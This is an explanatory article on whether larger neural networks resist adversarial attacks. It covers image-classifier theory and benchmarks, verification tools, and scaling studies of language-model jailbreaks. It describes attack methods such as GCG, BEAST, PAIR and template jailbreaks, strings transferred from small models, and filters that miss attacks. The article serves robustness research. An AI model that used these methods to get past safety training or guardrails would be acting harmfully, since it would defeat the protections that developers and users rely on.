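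Larger networks also resisted one-step attacks somewhat better after ordinary training. But size did not make up for training against an attack that was too weak. When the team trained networks against one-step attacks that could make large changes, the networks learned to recognise those attacks' changes and had no resistance to PGD.

For CIFAR-10, the team compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times as wide. After adversarial training, the wide network correctly classified 87.3 percent of unaltered photographs and 45.8 percent of those attacked with 20 steps of PGD. With ordinary training, it had correctly classified 95.2 percent of unaltered photographs, so training for robustness lowered its accuracy on them.

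Later studies found similar benefits from size. According to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Xie and Yuille's *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) showed that deeper networks, which have more layers, are more robust, and a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues showed the same for wider ones. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that larger classifiers also generally do better under attack on ImageNet.

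### A theorem on the size a robust network needs

Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under certain conditions, a small network cannot both fit its training data closely and respond smoothly to small changes. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where f is the network's output and ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between the inputs. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" whenever its output is above zero, and its output for some picture is 0.5. To change the answer, an attacker has to move the picture a distance of at least 0.5/L. That is 0.5 if L is 1, but only 0.005 if L is 100.

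The theorem concerns a network with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples, each a list of d numbers. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant must be at least

L ≥ √(nd/p)

The proof works by counting functions. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, assigned at random, and a function with Lipschitz constant L is fixed before anyone sees the data. In many high-dimensional settings, the values of a smooth function cluster tightly around their average, so the function cannot often be near both +1 and −1. At least one of those values has probability at most about e^(−d/L²). To fit all n examples, the function must produce the rare value for a good share of them, which has probability about e^(−nd/L²).

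A single function therefore almost never fits, but training can choose among many functions. If each of the p parameters could take k values, the network could represent at most k^p functions, and the chance that any of them fits is at most k^p·e^(−nd/L²). That chance is close to zero unless p is at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the bound.

MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues used, has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million.

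| Parameters | Lowest possible Lipschitz constant, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 200,000 | 15.3 |
| 1 million | 6.9 |
| 47 million | 1 |

A network with about 60,000 parameters could fit 60,000 labels, since solving that many equations normally takes about as many unknowns, but it could not fit them smoothly. Halving the network's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which its output changes with its input, requires four times as many parameters.

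Under the theorem, size is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth function to fit the training data perfectly. They construct one that stores every training picture with its label and adds a smooth bump around each picture. The function returns zero for any picture that is not close to a stored one, so it would be useless as a classifier.

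### How far the theorem applies

The result depends on several assumptions. A small shift in the parameters must change the output only slightly, and the parameter values cannot be enormous. The images must come from a distribution, or a mixture of distributions, that satisfies isoperimetry, the clustering property used in the proof. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. The labels must also contain some noise, and the network must fit them more closely than it could without memorising some of that noise.

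The conclusion therefore does not apply if a developer stops training before the network starts to fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that an earlier experiment found that early stopping helped robustness. The conclusion still applies to a small network trained to imitate a large one, because this would improve the bound by at most a logarithmic factor.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without the clustering assumption, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough, instead of nd. *Does Order Matter* (2026), which surveys this research, mentions a bound of order n^(1/d) for general distributions. For the digits, this is about 1.01, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The original theorem also uses squared error, which suits predicting numbers better than choosing labels. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava,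 2024) extends the theorem to a broad family of other error measures.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their bound with real data but called the comparison highly speculative. Pictures vary in fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, because neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other. If images of digits effectively have between 15 and 150 dimensions, the bound requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. Mądry and colleagues' networks became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters.

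Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust network for ImageNet, which has 14 million pictures, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion at the time, which would have explained why no good robust classifier existed. But the estimate assumes the images have a couple of thousand effective dimensions, and Bubeck and Sellke also cite a measurement of about 40, which gives 560 million parameters. Some networks already had that many. The theorem is therefore less useful for estimating how many parameters robustness takes than for showing that it takes more than accuracy does.

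### Returns to scale

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) note in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44 to 71 percent in about six years, and that the leading networks were often very large and came from industrial laboratories.

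To find out how much further computing power could take this, they trained 320 networks with between 36 and 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the use of artificial pictures made by another network. The best robust accuracy at each level of computation followed

accuracy = 50.86 × (computation)^0.01

Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02, which would raise an accuracy of 60 percent to 61.4 percent. Because the exponent is rounded, the result could range from 60.7 percent, with an exponent of 0.005, to 62.1 percent, with an exponent of 0.015. Even the higher figure is a small gain for ten times the computation.

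Computation depends on the length of training and the number of attack steps as well as on network size. Debenedetti and colleagues built a model to predict robust accuracy from the training choices, and the most important predictors were the use of artificial pictures, the loss function and the number of parameters. Size mattered more when artificial pictures were available. This is plausible, since extra parameters help little when a network is trained on a limited set of pictures.

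Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated size from data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial pictures of varying quality. For pictures of a given quality, they fitted

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + C

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and C is the loss that remains however large both become. Adding parameters reduces only the first term. With good artificial pictures, the most efficient way to spend four times as much computation is to roughly double both the network and the data.

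By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69 percent, was too large. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59 percent. They also estimated that a network half the most efficient size can match the performance of one at that size with only about 10 percent more computation.

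Their best network was larger than any in the fitting study and was trained on 500 million samples. It reached 73.71 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68 percent on unaltered images.

### A ceiling near 90 percent

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they also put at about 90 percent, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The estimate extrapolates far beyond training runs of around 10^21 operations and assumes that nobody finds a better training method.

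Some of the remaining errors may be due to the attacked pictures rather than the network. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had misclassified, and GPT-4 classified them too. They judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had left no clear object or had convincingly turned it into something else, such as a horse into another animal. Without those pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49 percent.

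The human figure of 90.46 percent assumes that people would have recognised every picture the network got right. It also comes from three researchers who knew what the study was about. Even so, some of the pictures are invalid, so part of the gap between 74 and 100 percent comes from a flaw in the test that a larger network could not fix.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that the network with 73.71 percent was still first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 in June 2026. The record may have stood partly because researchers stopped submitting entries. The 98 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the same leaderboard all date from 2024 or earlier.

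Size and robustness are also only loosely related in the rankings. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks a network of a type with about 36 million parameters ninth, and one of a type with about 266 million 43rd. The gap is probably due mainly to training methods and data.

### Proving that no attack works

A network that withstands AutoAttack might still fail against an untried attack. To rule this out, researchers use verification tools, which try to prove that no change within the limit can alter the network's answer for a particular picture. Such a proof is much narrower than the proof of seL4, which covers everything the kernel does.

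The tools start with the range of values that each pixel could take and calculate, layer by layer, the range that each neuron (a unit that combines several inputs into one number) could produce. If the correct class scores highest for every combination of values in the final ranges, the proof is complete. Simple versions of the method usually produce ranges that are too wide because they don't track how values depend on each other. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a calculation with ranges alone gives anything from −2 to 2.

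When the ranges are too wide, the tool splits the problem into cases. Many networks use neurons that output zero for negative values and pass positive values on unchanged. In each case, the tool assumes that a neuron is in one of these two states, which narrows the ranges. But 20 undecided neurons can give over a million combinations, and 50 can give more than 10^15, so the number of cases can quickly become unmanageable in larger networks.

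An annual competition tests verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the following results on image classifiers for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. Each case consists of one picture and a set of allowed changes.

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved robust | Successful attack found | Undecided |
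|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Simple fully connected networks | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic-sign networks with two-valued parameters | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet network | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

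The number of parameters does not determine how hard a proof is. The tool settled every case for the largest network, VGG-16, and left over a third undecided for the smallest. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than simple neurons, and the transformer test left out pictures that a basic method could already handle, as did the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet tests. Some of the VGG-16 cases allow changes to only one pixel, and the tools had an average of 20 minutes for each case, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers. The perfect score on VGG-16 therefore does not mean that tools can routinely prove a network of 138 million parameters robust.

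Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but this result needs confirmation. The test's designers had removed almost every picture with a known successful attack, so the test was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers in other tests.

The competition also included a method for rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. The rewritten network is just as robust as the original, so a proof of robustness can fail because of how a network is built rather than how it behaves.

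A better test of size compares networks of the same design. The competition report includes results for pairs of such networks, one with wider layers than the other. Researchers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 pictures per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each.

| Pictures and limit on changes | Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Proved robust | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
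| CIFAR-10, 2 of 255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 of 255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 of 255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

With the smaller limit on CIFAR-10, the tool ran out of time more than twice as often on the wide network as on the standard one, and it proved fewer of the wide network's answers robust. The wide network may still be more robust, because it would reach 74.61 percent if all the unfinished cases turned out to be robust, compared with 72.62 percent for the standard network. With the larger limit, width made almost no difference to the time needed. Greater size can therefore make robustness harder to prove without making the network less robust, but the effect depends on the limit and the pictures.

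AI has made the tools easier to build. Two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the competition with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344.

Proven robustness is still far lower than tested robustness. With changes of up to 8 on CIFAR-10, the best network in these pairs has proofs for about 35 percent of pictures, while the RobustBench leader withstands AutoAttack on about 74 percent. Much of the difference comes from the networks rather than the tools, because training a network so that proofs succeed lowers its accuracy. The standard network classified only 57 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, so no proof method could have raised its result above that.

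## A controlled test of language models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters

The image classifiers on a public leaderboard differ in so many ways that their ranking is weak evidence about the effect of size. Language models allow a cleaner comparison because some developers have trained models of many sizes on the same text in the same order. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Nikolaus Howe and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, attacked models from one such family, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, and measured how much computation the attacks took.

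### Models and tasks

Ten of the models belong to the Pythia family, which was released for research on how language models change with size. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text. To turn a model into a classifier, the team replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels. After this change, the smallest Pythia model had 7.6 million parameters and the largest had 11.6 billion.

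The other family was Qwen2.5, which is newer and much more capable. The team tested models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 gives a less controlled comparison because its developer put the models through several further stages of training and has not released the training text.

For each of six tasks, the team trained the classifiers on 20,000 examples.

| Task | Question | Lowest accuracy before attack, smallest Pythia | Lowest accuracy before attack, largest Pythia |
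|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations is the assistant more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% |

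A seventh task, StrongREJECT, consists of harmful requests that a chat model should refuse. The team used it only on the chat versions of Qwen2.5.

### Attacks and the test of success

All three attacks are automatic and change the prompt only by adding a short string of tokens to the end. RandomToken, the simplest, tries random strings until one works or it has made 1,280 attempts. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) improves its string step by step and needs the model's parameters to estimate which changes are most likely to cause an error. BEAST builds its string one token at a time and keeps the most promising versions, without using the parameters.

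Howe and colleagues ran GCG separately on each example, which is a stronger attack than searching for one string that works on all of them. They ran it for ten steps on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch but only two on the other classification tasks, to keep the success rates away from 0 and 100 percent. The results can therefore be used to compare model sizes but not tasks.

Classification suits a comparison across sizes because even tiny models can do it, and the smallest Pythia model recognises spam almost as well as the largest. The results also need no interpretation, since an attack succeeds if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The team left out every example that a model got wrong before the attack, because those errors might reflect low ability rather than low robustness. They also made sure that the text added by an attack did not change the right answer. In PasswordMatch and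 WordLength, the prompt includes an instruction to ignore anything after the second password or word. For the other tasks, the team checked a sample by hand.

Attacks on chat models have no such clear test, because somebody has to decide whether a reply counts as harmful. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG succeeded against a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 68.7 percent of a set of harmful requests when replies were judged only by how they began, but on 39.9 percent when GPT-4o judged them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, chose models that score texts, such as those that rank search results, for much the same reason that Howe's team chose classifiers. An attack on such a model has plainly worked if an irrelevant text outranks a relevant one.

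The results are harder to interpret for the Helpful and Harmless tasks, where no model reached 75 percent accuracy. A model that can solve 20 percent of the examples and guesses on the rest will be right 60 percent of the time, and two-thirds of its right answers will be lucky guesses, which an attacker can probably overturn easily. If larger models guess less often, they will look more robust on these tasks partly because they are better at them.

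StrongREJECT has a bigger problem of this kind. Before any attack, the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused only about 56 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 98 percent for the largest. Only the three largest models refused more than 90 percent.

### Size without adversarial training

Increasing model size greatly improved robustness on some tasks and not at all on others. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost 100 percent of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On WordLength, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. On Spam, GCG succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. The other two attacks produced a similar pattern, but size had a weaker effect.

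Across ten model sizes, with at least three training runs for each, larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable. Comparing only the two models above on Spam would have suggested that size makes a network more vulnerable, while comparing only the smallest and largest models on IMDB would have suggested the opposite.

Even where size helps, large gains in robustness require much larger models. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, which covered earlier results from the same project, Howe's co-author Gleave (2024) said that attack success on Spam fell from roughly 90 to 10 percent over the full range of Pythia sizes. That drop took a model about 1,500 times as large, which Gleave called "really quite inefficient".

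Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were also mixed. Larger ones resisted GCG and BEAST somewhat better on Harmless but not on Spam. Howe and colleagues suspect this is because larger models wrote much of the training text. Learning from that text may make a small model about as robust as a large one on an easy task like Spam, but not on a harder one. They did not test this. The largest Qwen2.5 model is also only 28 times the size of the smallest, which makes any trend harder to see.

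On the refusal task, by contrast, robustness rose steadily with size. The team attributes this to safety training, which the chat models had received and the classifiers had not. As evidence, they note that the curve resembles those of classifiers after several rounds of adversarial training. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders do not know whether the developer gave models of every size the same safety training.

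The smallest model's low refusal rate probably does not explain the trend. The team attacked only requests that a model had already refused, so they tested the smallest model on about half of the requests, presumably the most obviously harmful ones. This should have made the model look more robust than it was.

### Attack computation

Success rates depend on how long an attacker keeps trying, so Howe and colleagues also counted the arithmetic operations each attack used. A network with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token and about 4N more to calculate gradients. The same attack therefore takes about 1,500 times as much computation against the largest Pythia model as against the smallest, regardless of how vulnerable either model is.

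To remove this effect, the team divided the computation used in each attack by the computation used to pretrain the model. Pretraining on T tokens takes about 6NT operations, which for Pythia is 1.8 × 10¹² × N. Since the computation for each attack step is also proportional to N, a given number of steps uses the same share of pretraining computation at every Pythia size. If an attack on a larger Pythia model uses a larger share, it took more steps. The shares for Qwen2.5 are less certain because the team had to estimate how many tokens each model was trained on.

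Attack success rose smoothly with computation, roughly according to

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a·log₁₀(C) + b

where p is the attack success rate, C is the attack computation, and a and b are constants for a given model and attack. The fraction p / (1 − p) gives the odds of success, and a tenfold increase in computation multiplies those odds by 10^a. The following example assumes an attack that starts with a success rate of 1 percent.

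| Attack computation | Success rate if a = 1 | Success rate if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 3% |
| 100 | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 24% |

Even if a quick attack works equally well on two models, the one with the smaller slope a is therefore much better protected against a patient attacker.

By this measure, larger models were usually harder to attack and often had a smaller slope. Attacks on larger Pythia models consistently needed more steps to reach the same success rate, while attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers. The results also depended on the task. Model size made almost no difference to GCG's slope on PasswordMatch and WordLength, and RandomToken's slope on WordLength increased with model size.

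These trends are much more regular than the relation between size and success at a fixed attack strength. More computation kept raising the success rate, so a low rate means little unless we know how much computation the attack used.

### Adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist attacks, in repeated rounds:

1. Attack 200 training examples with GCG, using the model as it is now.
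2. Add the attacked examples to a growing pool.
3. Train the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some ordinary ones.

The model trains on 200 attacked and 800 ordinary examples in the first round, and on 800 attacked and 200 ordinary examples from the fourth round onwards. The selection favours recent and successful attacks. The team increased GCG from 8 steps in the early rounds to 64 in the last rounds because a model soon learns to withstand an attack of fixed strength.

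On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds reduced it to below 5 percent for models of every size. For Pythia on the Spam task, an attack using a millionth of the pretraining computation succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

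The models' accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training had made Mądry and colleagues' photograph classifier less accurate.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given robustness, but each round took more computation, and the total was higher. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, quantified these trends by reanalysing the team's data for eight Pythia sizes up to 2.6 billion parameters, using a preregistered method. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10 percent under 128 steps of GCG. On Spam, the computation needed to reach it grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, while the number of training examples fell as N^−0.42.

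| For a model ten times as large | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Training examples needed | 0.38 |
| Computation for adversarial training | 4.0 |
| Computation for pretraining | 10 |
| Adversarial training as a share of pretraining | 0.40 |

The two exponents are consistent because the computation per example grows in proportion to N. If the number of examples falls as N^−0.42, total computation should grow as about N^0.58. Adversarial training took about 0.3 percent of the pretraining computation for the smallest model in the analysis and 0.03 percent for the largest. On the other three tasks Canale examined, the exponent for computation was between 0.35 and 0.49.

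The estimate of 0.60 may be too low because the original team trained small models for more rounds than large ones. To use similar computation at every size, they scheduled 60 rounds for the smallest models and as few as 5 for the largest. The attacks in training therefore strengthened more slowly for small models, which probably made these models look harder to protect than they are. The four smallest sizes had identical schedules, but the exponent for those alone is 0.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the schedules lowered the estimate. The reanalysis uses the original training runs, so it does not replicate them.

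Howe and colleagues found no sign that larger models increase their advantage from round to round. Models in the same family improved at similar rates, so a large model that started with an advantage kept it.

### Attacks the model has not trained against

A developer cannot know which attacks a model will face, so the team trained models on one attack and tested them on others.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
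|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | All sizes kept their protection |
| GCG | BEAST | All sizes were protected, with no advantage for large models |
| RandomToken | GCG | Small models gained more than large ones |
| GCG at the end of the prompt | GCG nine-tenths of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection, small ones less |
| GCG at the end of the prompt | GCG at the start | No size was reliably protected |

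Moving the string a short distance was enough to undo much of the training for small Pythia models. Large models seem to have learned something more general about the attack than where to expect it. Their advantage disappeared when the team put the string at the start of the prompt, although they ran that test only once per model. Results also varied by task, as all the Qwen2.5 models coped with the moved string on Spam, but the smallest did not on Harmless.

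Training on RandomToken reversed the advantage. It lowered GCG's success against small models from above 95 percent to below 75 percent, but helped larger models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learned a simple rule, to treat strange text at the end of a prompt as suspicious, and that larger models had little left to gain from it. The protection was poor even for the small models. In Canale's reanalysis, no model trained on RandomToken reached the 10 percent target against GCG at any point.

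Tamber and colleagues found larger gaps when the attacks differed in kind. They trained a search-ranking model to resist unrelated sentences inserted into a text, which cut the success rate of such insertions from 21.1 percent to 0.2 percent. But the success rate of attacks that swap individual tokens rose from 97.9 percent to 100 percent.

### When both sides double their computation

To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2 percent success rate on a single input against the computation the developer has spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic. A straight line with slope s then means that the attacker's cost A grows with the defender's computation D as

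A = c·D^s

where c is a constant for a given model size. If s were 1, doubling the adversarial training would double the cost of an attack. In the team's experiments s was below 1 at every size. The table shows what happens if s is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, and both sides start with one unit.

| Times both sides double | Defender has spent | Attacker needs | Attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|
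| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 1,024 |

After one doubling, the attacker has 1.4 times as much computation as the attack requires, and after ten doublings 32 times as much. The training is still useful, because after ten doublings the attack requires 32 times as much computation as it did at the start. But a defender who only matches the attacker's growth in computation falls steadily behind. In the 2024 talk, Gleave described the computation needed for attack and defence as growing in proportion, so the final results are less favourable to defenders than the early ones. The results are even worse for defenders when the attacker uses a new attack or puts the string somewhere else.

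The defender can also switch to a larger model. On the team's plots for Spam, the lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, so after the same amount of adversarial training, a larger model takes more computation to attack. Suppose again that s is 0.5. If the developer doubles the training and also moves to a model whose c is 1.5 times as high, the attacker needs 1.4 × 1.5, or about 2.1, times as much computation, so doubling it is no longer enough. Howe and colleagues conclude that if the lines keep moving in this direction, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computation than defending it.

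That is a long extrapolation, because the largest Pythia classifier has 11.6 billion parameters and the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. The trend is also clearest in Pythia, an older and weaker family. Adversarially trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes were harder to tell apart.

Part of the movement comes from the extra compute needed to run a larger model. If a model is ten times as large, each attack or training step takes about ten times as much compute. With a slope of 0.5, this alone raises c by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, even if the larger model needs the same number of training steps and gives way after the same number of attack steps. This gives defenders no lasting advantage, because the compute they need rises just as fast. They gain one only if larger models need fewer rounds of training or withstand more attack steps. The falling number of training examples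 in Canale's analysis is some evidence that they do, subject to the doubt about the training schedules.

The plots also compare adversarial training, which a developer runs once, with attacks, which in these experiments must be computed again for every input. But real attackers can share strings that work, and a model may face many attackers. According to Gleave, defence took orders of magnitude more computation than a single attack. Gleave also pointed out that larger models are more valuable to exploit, which could cancel the benefit of making them harder to exploit.

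Training methods that need less computation might help defenders more than size does. GCG is slow because it has to search for actual text. Latent adversarial training instead disturbs the numbers inside the network directly, which Howe and colleagues thought might change the slopes. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, reduced the computation per step of latent training for language-model classifiers by a further 29.6 percent on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. A developer can then run about 1.4 times as many steps with the same computation. If the reduction is the same throughout training, it moves the line without making it steeper.

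### Chat models and filters

The study includes only one generative task, and it tested GCG on chat models of at most 14 billion parameters. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* likewise reports that GCG works less well on larger generative models. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured attack computation for chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They compared GCG with PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, and with JailBroken, which uses ready-made templates. Computation figures are in trillions of operations.

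| Attack | Cost of reaching 50% success, 0.5 billion parameters | Cost of reaching 50% success, 7 billion parameters | Success within ten queries, 0.5 billion parameters | Success within ten queries, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| JailBroken | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

The compute needed for GCG rose 20-fold, but most of that increase has little to do with robustness. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so the same number of GCG steps would have taken roughly 15 times as much compute. The success rates are better evidence, and they show a real gain in robustness against GCG but almost none against the two attacks that use ordinary language, which also need much less compute.

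An attacker may not need the extra computation that a direct attack on a larger model takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues also prepared GCG strings on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and used them against the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a newer family. The strings worked on 15 percent of the harmful requests, far below the rates for direct attacks in the table, but the computation needed to prepare them depended on the small model's size.

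They also compared two versions of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, one of which had received extra safety training. The extra training slightly lowered the templates' success rate, from 86 to 83 percent, but raised GCG's from 36 to 67 percent. The training used harmful requests in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's strings. Safety training can therefore make a model of the same size more robust to one attack but less robust to another.

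Howe's team did not combine their classifiers with filters that check a prompt before it reaches the model. One such filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, as it usually does with random-looking strings. In a small check on 21 examples, BEAST raised the text's maximum perplexity in only 2 cases and its average perplexity in 9. Perplexity also varied widely among ordinary prompts, so any cut-off would have missed many attacks or blocked many harmless prompts. Howe and colleagues concluded that the filter might help alongside other defences but would not be practical alone.

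Other filters are language models trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, so the results on classifiers are directly relevant to them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that smaller filters were more accurate in two families. The 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma classified 62.4 percent of prompts correctly, compared with 54.7 percent for the 9-billion version. LlamaGuard-3 classified 59.9 percent correctly with 1 billion parameters and 48.4 percent with 8 billion. However, these figures include prompts that a filter would have misjudged without any attack, so the larger filters may have been worse at the task itself rather than easier to attack.

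## Jailbreak tests on small and large chat models

Chat models' replies are harder to score than classifiers' because they have no fixed right answers, and studies of how model size affects jailbreaks contradict one another. In an early study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues asked people to draw harmful replies out of models in conversation. The testers made almost 39,000 attempts on four types of model from the AI company Anthropic, each at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

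| Type of model | How it worked | Trend as size grew |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Continued the text, with no safety training | Flat |
| Prompted | The plain model, with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | Produced several replies and showed only those that another model rated least harmful | Flat, but hardest to attack at every size |
| Human feedback | Received further training towards replies that people preferred | Harder to attack |

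Size mattered only for the models trained with human feedback. The steady gain that Howe and colleagues found on their refusal task fits this pattern, because those chat models had also received safety training. But rejection sampling protected the smallest model better than human feedback protected the largest, though often by choosing evasive replies.

### Families from 7 to 70 billion parameters

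*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 33 models against 18 kinds of attack. Within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it found no correlation between size and robustness. Robustness varied widely between families, so the paper concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

Mazeika and colleagues tested GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string to the prompt, on two sizes of Llama 2. It succeeded 31.8 percent of the time against the 7-billion-parameter model and 30.2 percent of the time against the 13-billion-parameter model. They then used GCG for adversarial training on another 7-billion-parameter model, which cut the attack's success rate to 5.9 percent. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG.

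HarmBench counts a reply as harmful if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if it does it badly, so malicious code full of bugs still counts. This rule is meant to keep a model's ability from affecting its safety score. Requests for copyrighted text are an exception because the reply has to contain the actual text, and on those requests attacks succeeded more often against the largest models. The team suspects that smaller models could not reproduce the text. Whether size appears to matter can therefore depend on whether failed attempts count as harmful.

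The comparison also covers only a tenfold range of sizes, and none of the models in it has fewer than 7 billion parameters.

### Fifty-nine small models

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 models below that range, with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They asked the models 70 harmful questions, first directly and then through eleven kinds of jailbreak. Across all the models, the rank correlation between size and average attack success was +0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance.

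For two of the attacks, larger models were clearly more vulnerable. The correlation between size and vulnerability was +0.44 for AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to vary jailbreak templates written by people, and +0.50 for SimpleAdaptive, which combines an elaborate template with an optimised string. Both depend on the target understanding a long, fairly complicated prompt. Neither worked on the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, but they succeeded 87 and 93 percent of the time against the 1-billion-parameter version.

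The smaller Gemma model probably did not detect the danger. Wang and colleagues used another model to rate each reply's relevance to the harmful question. The model families that best resisted complicated attacks gave the least relevant replies, because they had failed to follow the attacker's request.

The results for the Qwen3 family show how much the choice of attack matters. The largest of the four models was not among the 59, but the team tested it the same way for comparison.

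| Qwen3 parameters | Direct request | AutoDAN | SimpleAdaptive | GCG | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 35.7% | 48.6% | 41.4% | 51.4% | 45.2% |
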